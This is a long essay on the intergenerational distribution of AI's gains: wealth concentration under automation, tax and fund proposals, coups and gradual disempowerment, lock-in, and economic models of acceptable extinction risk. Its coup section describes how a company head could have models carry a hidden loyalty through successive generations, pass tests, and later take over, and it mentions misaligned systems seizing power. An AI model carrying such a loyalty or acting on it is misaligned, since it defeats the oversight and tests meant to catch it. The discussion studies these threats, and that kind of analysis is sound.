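The starting distribution of wealth would then matter a lot. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. Of the publicly traded shares that American households own, the richest 1% hold 54% and the poorer half hold 1%. Poorer families that do have wealth often have much of it in a house, which is of little use in automated production. Many AI start-ups are also private, so ordinary savers can't invest in them.

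Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality in a fully automated America might settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If some families kept saving more or earning higher returns than others, inequality would keep rising.

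For people born later, the most important step in the argument is how the young acquire capital. Today, a young person with none can work, save and own some by retirement. Under full automation, her prospects would depend on how much her parents owned and how much of it they passed on. If her grandfather gambled away the family's shares, nobody in the family could earn them back by working.

Whole countries could be in the same position. Poor countries have been catching up by bringing modern equipment to workers whose labour was used inefficiently, but that doesn't help if the equipment no longer needs workers. This would affect a large share of future people, since most children are born in countries with little capital per person.

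Better medicine could make inheritance less reliable. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Dos Capital*, a reply to the essay, that if AI cures ageing, the very rich may not die, and so may leave no inheritance. If people lived for 1,400 years, the figure Bostrom gives, a child could wait more than a thousand years to inherit. Parents could give their wealth away earlier, but they would have to choose to.

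### Whether labour would really lose its share

The economist Garett Jones has sketched two ways capital's share might instead fall to zero, as Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) reports. People might always need some human labour, in which case a vast supply of machines would only make workers more valuable. Or capital might become so abundant that, like air, it had no price. In the second case, being born without capital would hardly matter, because what machines made would be nearly free. Jones's argument is a thought experiment, not a forecast, but it shows that owning the machines is worth a lot only if their output stays scarce enough to sell.

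Brian Albrecht makes a more detailed objection in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). He finds it plausible that AI will make machines a better substitute for workers and so raise capital's share of income. But he argues that this share would reach 100% only if machines replaced people perfectly in every task, or if capital kept growing without limit relative to labour.

Investors build more machines only while each new one earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. AI hardware goes out of date quickly, and if it loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return, a machine must earn 33% of its cost every year, however many machines already exist. If shortages of land or energy push earnings below that level, investors stop adding capital, perhaps when capital's share of income has reached 70% or 80%.

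Albrecht is right that this condition is demanding, and Trammell and Patel don't show that the economy would meet it. But someone born without capital cares less about labour's share of income than about what her wage will buy. If labour's share fell from 60% to 20% while output per person grew tenfold, the average wage would more than triple. If output only doubled, the average wage would fall by a third.

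Trammell takes up the strongest case for labour himself in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). People might go on paying for things that have to come from a human being, such as a concert. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

10(1 − e<sup>−K</sup>) + (1 − e<sup>−L</sup>)

where K is the amount of machine-made goods she consumes and L is the amount of human work. Machines can give her up to ten units of satisfaction and people only one. Yet if L stays at 1 and prices follow the value of the last unit of each, labour's share of spending is about 9% when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. Once she has a warehouse full of machine-made goods, she would rather have a concert ticket than more of them.

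He doubts that this will happen in practice. People may also compete for things that machines can't multiply, such as natural beaches, and they may never tire of some things that machines can provide, such as extra years of life. Enjoying a human-made product also takes time, so if machine-made entertainment becomes extremely good, people may skip an ordinary concert even when it is free. And if the money did go to human performers, a few stars might collect most of it, which would raise labour's share without helping many people.

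However, he distinguishes labour's share of income from the level of wages. In the simplest models, wages rise even when machines can do everything, because people can still trade with the machines' owners. Italians, for example, receive a small share of the world's income but earn more than they would if they were the only people on Earth. He also thinks wages could fall to zero, so economists can't say whether someone born in 2060 will be able to live by working.

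### Two families over three generations

An example with invented figures shows why the answer matters. Suppose machines take over all paid work this year. One person in ten belongs to the Hart family and owns $2 million in shares. The other nine are Moores, who own nothing and until now have each lived on wages of $30,000 a year. Shares earn 10% a year after inflation, and the Harts spend 4% of their wealth each year and reinvest the rest of their returns. Generations are thirty years apart, and each couple has two children, who inherit everything and marry people as rich as themselves. Some versions of the example add a yearly tax of 1% on all capital, with the proceeds shared equally among everyone.

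| | Adults at the transition | Their children, 30 years later | Their grandchildren, 60 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax: what each Hart owns | $2 million | $11.5 million | $66 million |
| No tax: what each Hart spends a year | $80,000 | $460,000 | $2.6 million |
| No tax: what each Moore receives a year | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| 1% tax: what each Hart owns | $2 million | $8.6 million | $37.4 million |
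| 1% tax: what each Hart spends a year, before the payment | $80,000 | $346,000 | $1.5 million |
| 1% tax: what each Moore receives a year | $2,000 | $8,600 | $37,400 |

Without a tax or gifts, the economy grows 33-fold and the Moores get none of the gains. With the tax, the Moores' grandchildren are richer than any of their ancestors, but their parents and grandparents are much poorer than the Moores were when they had jobs. The Harts still spend forty times as much as the Moores' grandchildren.

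The living Moores would therefore have good reason to demand a higher tax. At 3%, they would receive $6,000 a year instead of $2,000. But if the Harts kept spending at the same rate, capital would grow more slowly, and the great-grandchildren would get about $86,000 a year instead of $161,000. People who need the money now and people born later can want different tax rates even when neither group owns anything.

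Wages would make more difference to the Moores than either tax. If they kept their jobs and their wages doubled every generation, the grandchildren would earn $120,000 a year with neither tax.

### Taxing capital or taxing spending

Trammell and Patel want a high and progressive tax on capital, with especially heavy taxes on large inheritances and perhaps a payment to every newborn. They expect inheritance taxes to discourage saving less than other taxes on capital, because people care less about their heirs' money than about their own. About half of what people leave behind is money they didn't live long enough to spend.

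Albrecht thinks a tax on capital could hurt the people it is meant to help. Savers who want a certain return after tax will save less if the tax cuts into it. Workers will then have fewer machines, so they will produce less and earn less. A worldwide tax would stop investors from moving their money abroad, but they could still spend it instead of investing it. This objection is serious while most people live on wages, but it is weaker in the Moores' world, where there are no wages to lower and the damage comes through slower growth.

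A worldwide tax would also be hard to arrange. An investor with equal holdings in two countries might respond to a tax increase in one by putting all her new investment in the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that with returns of 5% a year, it would take her roughly a decade to have twice as much in the low-tax country. With returns of 100%, it would take at most a year.

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recommend relying on consumption taxes while AI is replacing workers. They show that a steady 25% tax on spending has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages together with a one-off 20% tax on existing wealth. The tax would eventually reach fortunes made before the transition, even if the original owners' grandchildren spent them, and it wouldn't discourage saving.

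But a family that reinvests almost everything would pay very little consumption tax for a long time, while its capital and influence grew. *Consumption Taxes and the Constitution* (2026), a law article, argues that such taxes are unlikely to be a satisfactory answer to inequality. Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax would be efficient in the simplest model of an automated economy, but say ownership could still become completely concentrated. So a consumption tax could give the Moores' grandchildren an income without giving them any ownership of the economy.

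Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage in which AI systems use a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption. A tax on human spending would then miss most of the economy, so governments would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4%. People who care less about later generations would therefore set a higher rate, and the unborn have no part in that decision.

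### What would stop the living from taking the money back

A person born in 2100 can't vote in 2030 or sue anyone who breaks a promise to her. Any plan to share AI's gains with her has to last through decades in which other people could spend the money first.

The Windfall Clause, which researchers at Oxford proposed in 2020, is an AI company's promise to give away part of its profits for the general good if they pass some extraordinary level. The company makes this promise before it knows how rich it will become. A signed contract could be binding, but nothing obliges a company to sign, and the company that makes the fortune may be one that refused. A company could also honour the clause in full by giving all the money to people alive at the time. To protect people born later, the clause would need to require the company to put some of the money into a lasting fund and give somebody the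 legal power to defend it.

Governments could instead buy shares in AI companies through public wealth funds. Korinek and Lockwood like this because it works as insurance. If AI falls short of expectations, the fund earns a modest return, and if AI takes over most work, the fund grows just as wage tax revenue collapses. A fund can also pay children who inherit nothing from their parents.

Alaska shows how far the law can protect such a fund. The state has invested part of its oil revenue since the 1970s and pays a yearly dividend to residents, including children born long after the oil was sold. Its constitution stops politicians from spending the principal but doesn't protect the dividend. The governor cut the dividend by about half in 2016, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. A fund for AI wealth would need protection for both the principal and the dividend,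 and it would face much stronger pressure if many voters had no other income.

Universal Basic Capital would give everybody shares in AI companies. If governments handed them out only once, at the transition, they would all go to people already alive. Their children would get some only if their parents kept the shares and passed them on. An account for each newborn works better because it includes people born later. The United States has a small version under a law passed in 2025. The government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, though the law as passed provides no deposit for children born after that. At 10% a year after inflation, the $1,000 would grow to about $5,600 by age eighteen.

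Amodei proposes long-term income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers. Governments could pay for it by taxing the relevant companies or raising capital gains tax. He also mentions universal capital accounts. He would first try to slow job losses with measures such as insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work. That insurance helps people who once had a better-paid job, which someone born in 2060 may never have had. Income support could reach that person, but only if legislatures at the time still chose to pay for it.

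*Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues, 2025) argues that the law should guarantee access to AI for present and future citizens, because companies train AI on knowledge that the public produced over centuries. It notes that the European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies but gives citizens no right to use AI. Such a right might be harder to repeal than a yearly payment, especially if it were in a constitution. Honouring it would still cost money, because even a freely available AI model needs chips and electricity every time someone uses it. In this it differs from a drug, which other firms can often copy cheaply once the patent expires. People with no income would also still need food and housing.

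All of these plans need a government or court that will enforce them against very rich owners. Trammell and Patel think that as long as democracy lasts, full automation should make redistribution easier, since nobody has to be rewarded for hard work. Mowshowitz replies that if most people lose both their economic and military importance, whatever they receive is in effect charity.

### Being richer than any ancestor and still being left out

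Mowshowitz is much less worried than Patel about inequality itself. If he and his loved ones could have a thousand times what they have now and never age or die, he would gladly accept a world in which other people owned galaxies. Patel finds such inequality hard to justify even if everyone else has $10 million a year. Mowshowitz thinks a small tax could make everyone rich in absolute terms because total wealth would be so large. But he accepts that great wealth often turns into political power, so his bargain depends on the galaxy owners being willing to leave everyone else alone.

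Gabriel and Kasirzadeh go further than saying that nobody should be poor. They argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who contributed nothing to it, and that a mere opportunity to benefit isn't enough. Their five arguments appeal to human rights, beneficence, the accidents of birth, the shared growth of human knowledge and global economic justice. The argument about birth is largely about where a person is born, but it extends easily to when. The Harts' grandchildren have millions of dollars' worth of shares and the Moores' grandchildren have none, though neither group did anything to deserve the difference.

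The human-rights argument is strongest for people who lack food, shelter or medicine, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that it no longer applies once people's basic needs are met. It would give the Moores a strong claim to the tax payment in its early years, when $2,000 or $8,600 a year might not be enough to live on. By itself, it would give their grandchildren little reason to ask for more than $37,400. To ask for more, they would need an argument about fairness, such as the one from the accidents of birth, or one about their share in the knowledge that earlier generations built together.

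Growth also can't supply everything the grandchildren might want. AI could make food, clothes and medicine cheap enough for every Moore to have plenty, but it can't make more natural beaches. If the Harts spend forty times as much as the Moores, they can outbid them for the existing ones. Even a Moore who lives to 150 in perfect health might never be able to buy land on the coast where her great-grandparents spent their holidays.

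## Checking whether a few could rule everyone born later

The Moores' grandchildren will get their $37,400 a year only if someone keeps collecting the tax from the Harts. The Harts would rather not pay it, and the Moores have no jobs, so they can't strike to keep it in place. The payments will therefore depend on who controls the police, the courts and the machines sixty years from now.

Rulers have always needed other people. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into the city, but officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to keep records and workers to pay for both, and any of them can refuse. If machines that never refuse replaced them all, later generations could be in a weaker position than people today, even if the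 AI transition killed nobody.

### Coups that need few people

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, examines the quickest way this could happen. Large projects have so far required many people to cooperate. Amazon, for instance, needs 1.5 million, as Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. With a large enough AI workforce, a small group could seize a government without persuading anyone.

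She describes three ways to take control of a country's military AI. A head of state could have the systems trained to obey him personally instead of the law. Someone far ahead in hacking could take over or disable many of them at once. Or the head of an AI company could give them a secret loyalty to himself. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she explained how this third way could work. He tells the company's models to build the loyalty into the next generation, which builds it into the one after. The models behave normally in tests, so the government buys them for its offices and its army. Years later he orders them to take over, or perhaps only to ignore some orders from others. He might not need many military systems, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the rest of the army stayed out.

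Once in power, he would be hard to remove. Strikes and uprisings would achieve little if machines did all the work and fighting. His AI workers would also stay loyal, since a regime could keep a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and regularly replace them with fresh copies, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

The best reason to doubt that a few people could seize lasting power is that so many powerful people would want to stop them. Mature democracies almost never have coups, and legislators, generals and rival companies would all be worse off after one. If a government bought AI from several companies and had each company's models inspect the others', plotters would have to corrupt every company's models. This protection would be much weaker if one company were so far ahead that no other company's models could find what it had hidden.

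The plotter also has to trust his AI systems. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about the report, points out that a plotter with no people to control these systems would make it very easy for misaligned ones to seize power for themselves. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but a careless one would expose everyone born later to the risk of takeover by AI as well as by him.

A coup in one country also leaves other governments in power, at least at first. Rival governments could limit how far the new ruler's power spreads, though perhaps with terrible consequences. Patell and Guest (2026) warn in *Demonstrating Restraint* that states which see American AI as a severe enough threat may take extreme preventive action against the United States, even if the AI could never have given it the dominance they fear.

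### Losing control without a coup

People could also lose their say without anyone plotting to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they can't run without people. For over a century about 60% of American national income has gone to labour, and household spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so companies need people as workers and customers. Governments educate children and extend rights partly because educated, willing citizens produce more and fight better.

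The process might begin when a firm lets AI choose its suppliers and investments because its competitors already do. Wages shrink as a share of income, and the government comes to depend on taxes from AI profits, which gives it less reason to please its citizens. Governments that live on oil revenue already work this way, since they can keep the elite and the army loyal with money that didn't come from the public. AI surveillance lets the police head off protests before they start, and AI systems draft laws too complicated for citizens to follow. Everyone who hands over a decision has a sensible reason, and those who refuse lose business or fall behind militarily.

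Redistribution, the obvious remedy, could make the problem worse. If the government supports the Moores instead of living on their taxes, it no longer needs them and can threaten to withdraw its support. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden. People would make up for lost economic power by relying more on the state just as their influence over it was weakening.

Hadshar imagines the result in the United States. Elections continue, but AI systems biased towards the big technology companies help the parties pick candidates. Nobody has a job, so voters choose whoever offers the best handouts, and are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a handful of people decide foreign policy, investment and much of what the public hears.

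In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich but lose their influence. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people can't meet their basic needs. Later generations could go from the first to the second because, having already lost their influence, they would be unable to stop it. The loss could become permanent because a company that gained economic power could use it to influence laws and public opinion, and so gain more power.

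Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds the account implausible as a forecast. He says it includes the feedback that makes matters worse but omits the feedback that would slow the decline, such as people noticing what is happening, organising and fighting back. He expects that serious social conflict could break out before the most advanced AI exists, because people see it coming. Kulveit had already answered a related objection in a follow-up post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. He agrees that states can regulate economies and culture can influence states, but argues that all three become less reliant on people at the same time, so people cannot count on any one of them to fix the others.

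Jedlička is probably right that people would resist at some point before a society ended up ruled by a few. But resistance works best while people have something to withhold. Workers can strike while employers need them, but if the conflict came only after machines had replaced them, they might lose.

### Rulers who never hand over

Tyrannies have often ended or softened because the tyrant died. The medicine that superintelligence is supposed to bring could keep a tyrant alive. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s, or trained an AI to imitate him closely. He could then have lived indefinitely and staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

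A ruler could also make his wishes outlast him. He could train an AI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it, put it in charge of the military and police systems, and store copies in several places. Officials could reload the original to check later versions that had learned enough to drift from it. They could also ask it what the constitution was meant to say, while Americans can only argue about what James Madison meant. With enough control over how new minds form, the regime could produce a population that approved of it, so it might not need secret police.

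If a few people ruled everyone born later, this would be lock-in, since nobody born later could undo it. A milder form could occur if owners never died, because the same few people could then own most of the economy in both 2200 and 3200.

Past autocracies have rarely been that durable, but how reassuring this is depends on whether the things that brought them down would still threaten a regime with advanced AI. A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year has about one chance in 600 million of lasting a thousand years. If AI cut the yearly chance to 0.01%, the regime would have a 90% chance of lasting that long. To cut it that far, AI would have to remove the threats from succession crises, mutinies, revolts, foreign conquest and the regime's own blunders, all at the same time.

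MacAskill thinks a government could secure its rule over later generations in stages, which he calls reaching "lock-in escape velocity". A government secure for ten years would use them to make itself secure for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. Ten such stages would take it past ten thousand years. However, if each stage had a 10% chance of failing, only about a third of such governments would get through all ten, so a government would have to become much more secure over time, as well as plan further ahead.

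Foreign rivals would be especially hard to remove. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that permanent lock-in requires one power to take over everything, and he doubts that AI will improve suddenly enough to let anyone do that. MacAskill's partial answer is that if defending territory became far easier than attacking it, several tyrannies could each last without conquering the others. Owners can also lose power to economic rivals. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

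Some of the conditions that would give humanity existential security would also help whoever was in charge stay in power. A world without wars, dangerous inventions or unexpected shocks is much safer for everyone, including a bad government, which would face very few threats to its rule. Later generations would therefore want a way to replace their rulers to be in place before the world becomes that stable.

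### Surviving and flourishing

Even without a tyrant, a rich and secure future could fall far short of what it might have been. In *Better Futures*, the essay series that includes the one on lock-in, MacAskill separates the chance that humanity survives from how good the future is if it does. If the chance of survival is 80%, and surviving futures achieve on average 10% of the value of the best feasible one, the expected value of the future is 8% of the best feasible. Removing every risk of extinction would raise that to 10%, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%.

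The 10% is only an illustration, but *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) gives a reason to expect a low figure. It argues that a truly great future is a narrow target, which even an abundant society could easily miss. In one of its models, the value of the future is the product of many factors, each between zero and one. A civilisation could have excellent medicine, lasting peace and plenty for every human, yet keep trillions of conscious AI workers in misery. It would do well on most factors, but its very low score on one would make the whole product low.

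*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critical review, objects that a product of such factors can never fall below zero. This is a real fault, since a future with more suffering than happiness would surely be worse than an empty one. Correcting it would strengthen the case for caring about how the future goes.

The model measures the future against the best that anyone could achieve, a much more demanding baseline than life today. Moorhouse warns in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value needn't be barren. It might be like our own world with all its harms removed. In a future that achieves 1% of what was possible, a woman born in 2200 could have a longer, freer and happier life than anyone alive today. *Better Futures* doesn't show that the AI transition would leave her worse off, though it does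 show how much her generation could still have to put right.

Later generations would need the power to change course in order to correct their predecessors' mistakes. The Romans thought slavery was normal, and later generations abolished it because they could argue with their ancestors' views and overturn their laws. MacAskill suspects that moral progress depends partly on new people who grow up without fixed opinions. If the first people to control superintelligence also chose what every later mind believed, even well-meaning rulers could make their blind spots permanent. MacAskill thinks events this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty about how good the future will be, mostly through changes other than extinction or an AI takeover.

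### What fast and slow development do to power

The faster AI improves, the more a small lead matters. If the power of AI systems doubles every two years, a company six months ahead of its nearest rival has systems about 19% more powerful. If their power doubles every month, the same lead makes its systems 64 times as powerful, and the company might be able to fool any inspector. A country that wins an AI race could also be taken over from within. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns of "snap coups" by whoever controls the winning system.

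Slower development would give legislatures time to write rules for military AI, and rivals time to catch up, but they would have to use it. Governments regulate medicines and aeroplanes fairly well, so *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) is too sweeping when it argues that democracy in a capitalist society can't hold the growing power of AI to account, and that people who expect it to are deceiving themselves. But if a country spends ten extra years becoming used to AI officials and AI police, the delay may do nothing for its citizens' influence.

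Carlsmith favours restraint, but he also worries that enforcing a slowdown could concentrate power. Within one country the problem is manageable, because a regulator could approve or forbid new AI systems without owning them, just as an aviation authority can ground airliners without building any. Hostile countries have no neutral regulator. To judge whether an American system is safe, inspectors would have to see how it works, and the United States would assume that some of them would tell China. This creates pressure to merge all AI development into a single project, or to let one dominant country police the rest. In either case, the people who decide who may build powerful AI would also control the most powerful AI.

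Enforcement could also be very intrusive. Inspectors can look for large data centres, but better methods steadily reduce the computing power needed for a given level of performance. Carlsmith cites an estimate that this requirement halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need a little over two years to catch up with a leader who had paused. To prevent this, governments would have to watch researchers as well as buildings, and Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody was cheating "extremely scary in itself".

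Carlsmith notes that unrestrained development could also concentrate power, so he doesn't conclude that restraint would do so overall. Countries might even accept a slowdown precisely to stop a rival from gaining military supremacy. He suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, opening their work to scrutiny and setting an expiry date on their powers. He also warns that democracies which slow down could lose their lead to authoritarian states, whose rulers might then entrench themselves. 80,000 Hours points out that even ordinary regulation can shift the danger, because officials who can stop a company's chief executive from seizing power may find it easier to seize power themselves.

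In the invented example, slower development cuts the chance of lasting bad rule from 5% to 2%. If heavy-handed enforcement instead raised that chance above about 5.6%, people born after the transition would be more likely to live under bad rule on the slower path than on the fast one. But if lasting bad rule is as bad as extinction, the slower path would remain the better choice until the chance reached about 13%, because slower development also halves the chance that AI kills everyone. These thresholds depend entirely on the made-up figures, but they show that a critic of haste who wants a worldwide ban needs to say who would enforce it and how anyone could later dismiss the enforcers.

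### Telling broad control from capture

Capture means that the gains of AI go mainly to a small group and its successors. One possible sign is a market dominated by a few companies. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through direct software connections, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* quotes OpenAI researchers who think private spending on advanced AI may now exceed the military research budget of nearly every country. These are reasons to pay attention, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is right that concentration alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment. One also has to explain why the usual means of correction would fail.

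So the more useful signs concern whether people outside the leading group can still make it change course. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of big corporate decisions that AI makes, how complicated laws have become, and how much elections still affect results. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that countries may be safer if even their adversaries keep people in charge of their armed forces, and asks whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons could allow for human disobedience. The table combines signs like these with the dangers above.

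| What to check | Broad control | Capture |
|---|---|---|
| Military and police orders | People can refuse unlawful ones, and AI systems answer to the law | AI systems obey one person or office |
| Elections | A new government can change how the state uses AI | Governments change and the same people go on deciding |
| Public money | The state still depends on many taxpayers | A few AI companies pay for the state, which pays everyone else |
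| Inspection | Independent auditors can test the most capable models for hidden loyalties | Only the owners know what the models will do |
| Access to AI | Courts and legislatures have systems about as good as the owners' | The best systems stay with the owners |
| Emergency powers | They lapse unless an independent body renews them | Those who hold them can renew them |
| People born without wealth | They can still gain office and influence | Positions pass to heirs or never fall vacant |

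No single row is enough to answer the question. A country might depend on three AI companies for most of its revenue and still have courts that can make those companies open their models to inspection. It would be much more serious if the companies ignored such a court order and neither the government nor voters could do anything about it.

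## Weighing the gains against the risk when the alternative is no advanced AI

Suppose a successful AI transition makes everyone much richer, rather than a few people capturing the gains. Economists have a standard method for estimating how much risk that wealth is worth, based on how people already trade money against risk, such as by taking a hazardous job for higher pay. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) applies this method to advanced AI, with a world that doesn't use it as the baseline.

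### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's first model, humanity can run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes and then switch it off for good. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a yearly rate *g*, and each year brings a probability δ (delta) of extinction. After *T* years, consumption has risen from *c*<sub>0</sub> to *c*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>*gT*</sup>, and the chance that humanity has survived is e<sup>−δ*T*</sup>. To keep things simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount every year for ever. Expected welfare is then

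e<sup>−δ*T*</sup> × (*N*/ρ) × *u*(*c*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>*gT*</sup>)

where *N* is the number of people, ρ is the rate at which we discount the future, and *u* is the wellbeing a person gets from a year at a given level of consumption.

Running the AI for one more year raises everyone's consumption by a fraction *g* but carries a chance δ that everyone dies. To compare the two, Jones measures the value of a year of life, *v*, in years of consumption. American policymakers' figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about six. Another year of AI is worth having while δ × *v* is less than *g*, so the time to stop is when *v* reaches *g*/δ.

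That time comes because *v* rises as people get richer. Each extra dollar adds less to their lives, while the lives they could lose get better. Jones sets *g* at 10%, five times the long-run American growth rate. People should then stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption if δ is 1%, or five years if δ is 2%. Americans are already at six, so they should never switch the AI on if δ is 2%.

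Jones says that he made up both values of δ, but the rule behind them is useful whatever the true risk. Under it, AI is worth using only if growth is more than six times the yearly chance of extinction. At a risk of 1% a year, growth of 5% would not be enough. Growth may well be that slow at first. In the simulations described in Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), it accelerates gradually because the tasks that machines can't yet do are weak links that hold back the rest. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises his view in its title. Jones adds that weak links could also bring the danger forward, since someone who wants to do harm may need to break only one of them.

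### What extra riches are worth

With δ at 1%, the best time to stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones compares two assumptions.

Under *logarithmic utility*, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. If we measure consumption *c* as a multiple of today's, Jones's figures give *u* = 6 + ln *c*, and *v* equals *u*. For *v* to rise from six to ten, ln *c* must reach 4, so consumption must rise about 55-fold. That takes 40 years at 10% a year. On this assumption, it is best to accept the chance of extinction over those years, which is 1 − e<sup>−0.4</sup>, or about 33%.

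Under *bounded utility*, wellbeing approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. Risk aversion measures how fast extra consumption loses value, and is 1 for logarithmic utility. If risk aversion is 2, Jones's figures give *u* = 7 − 1/*c*. Wellbeing is 6 today, 6.5 with twice as much consumption and 6.99 with a hundred times as much, and it never reaches 7. In this case *v* = 7*c* − 1, which reaches ten when consumption is only 57% above today's, so people should run the AI for four and a half years and accept a 4% chance of extinction. If risk aversion is 3, they should stop after consumption rises 27% and accept about a 2% chance.

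Logarithmic utility has the hard-to-believe implication that if AI offered infinite consumption at once, people should accept any risk short of certain death. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that many economists assume a risk aversion above 1.

People at different incomes should also accept different levels of risk. SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Jones's institute at Stanford, explains that an extra thousand dollars matters more to the poor, so poor countries might tolerate more risk. Under the bounded formula, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half as much as the average American. That person should want to use even the AI with a 2% yearly risk for about five years. Jones also worries that entrepreneurs who build AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person.

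By contrast, the abundance expected from advanced AI would add almost nothing to the lives of people born later, according to the bounded formula. If growth of 2% a year made Americans in 2200 about 31 times as rich as today without advanced AI, they would already have more than 99% of the wellbeing that wealth can provide.

### Why longer lives change the answer

In Jones's second model, society makes a single choice between adopting AI permanently and never using it. Adoption carries a one-off risk that everyone dies immediately. Without AI, incomes grow by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, either growth rises to 10% or consumption becomes infinite immediately. AI may also halve the death rate, which raises life expectancy to 200 years. The table shows the largest risk of extinction worth accepting in each case.

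| Risk aversion | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If risk aversion is 3, the acceptable risk without any medical gain is close to the 2% that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested he might accept. Making everyone infinitely rich hardly raises the acceptable risk, but halving the death rate raises it to about 25%.

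Extra consumption has to pass through a utility function that flattens out, but an extra year of life comes with a full year's wellbeing. As Jones puts it, longer lives and extinction are "in the same units", because someone who dies of cancer and someone killed by AI both lose the rest of their lives. Most of the jump in the table follows from simple arithmetic. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year after allowing for births, and deaths add another 1%, so the whole future is worth 1/0.02 = 50 years at today's level of welfare. Halving the death rate makes it worth 1/0.015, or about 67 years. The gamble pays if the chance of survival times 67 is more than 50, which is true for any risk below 25%. (Bostrom's threshold of 97% for people now alive is so high because he expects a far larger gain in years.)

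This result assumes that without AI the death rate would stay at 1% permanently, but under Amodei's prediction human researchers would eventually achieve much of the improvement themselves. If they halved the death rate twenty years later than AI would, the same arithmetic would give an acceptable risk of about 8% rather than 25%. If they took a century longer than AI, it would give about 22%. A century's delay matters nearly as much as never getting the improvement only because, at these discount rates, people living in a hundred years count for about a seventh as much as people living now.

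### Where posterity drops out of the sum

In Jones's first model, the number of future people does not affect how much extinction risk is worth accepting. The factor *N*/ρ, which covers how many people there are and how much their future counts, multiplies both the lives that extinction would destroy and the growth that survivors would enjoy, so it cancels. Under logarithmic utility, the highest acceptable risk of extinction is one chance in three, whether humanity's future holds ten billion people or ten trillion.

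The cancellation depends on the model's assumption that nobody gets richer unless the AI is running, which means every later generation gains from AI by the same proportion. If people would get richer anyway, the gain from AI shrinks with each generation, but extinction would still deprive every later generation of everything.

In Jones's second model, the acceptable risk depends on how fast incomes would grow without AI. With a risk aversion of 2, infinite consumption would be worth a one-in-seven chance of extinction if the economy would otherwise never grow. If incomes would otherwise grow by 2% a year, the acceptable risk falls to one in fourteen, the 7.1% in the table. With this growth, the acceptable risk also depends on how much weight future generations receive. It drops to 3.1% when Jones discounts the future less, and approaches zero as the discount rate does. So someone who gives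 distant generations full weight, and thinks they would become rich without AI, should accept almost no risk of extinction to make people rich sooner.

Longer lives again reverse this. With the lower discount rate and a halved death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%. That figure needs care because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. He therefore gives a simpler example in which the same number of people are born each year whatever happens. If AI doubles their lifespans, a utilitarian who doesn't discount the future should accept a risk of up to 50%.

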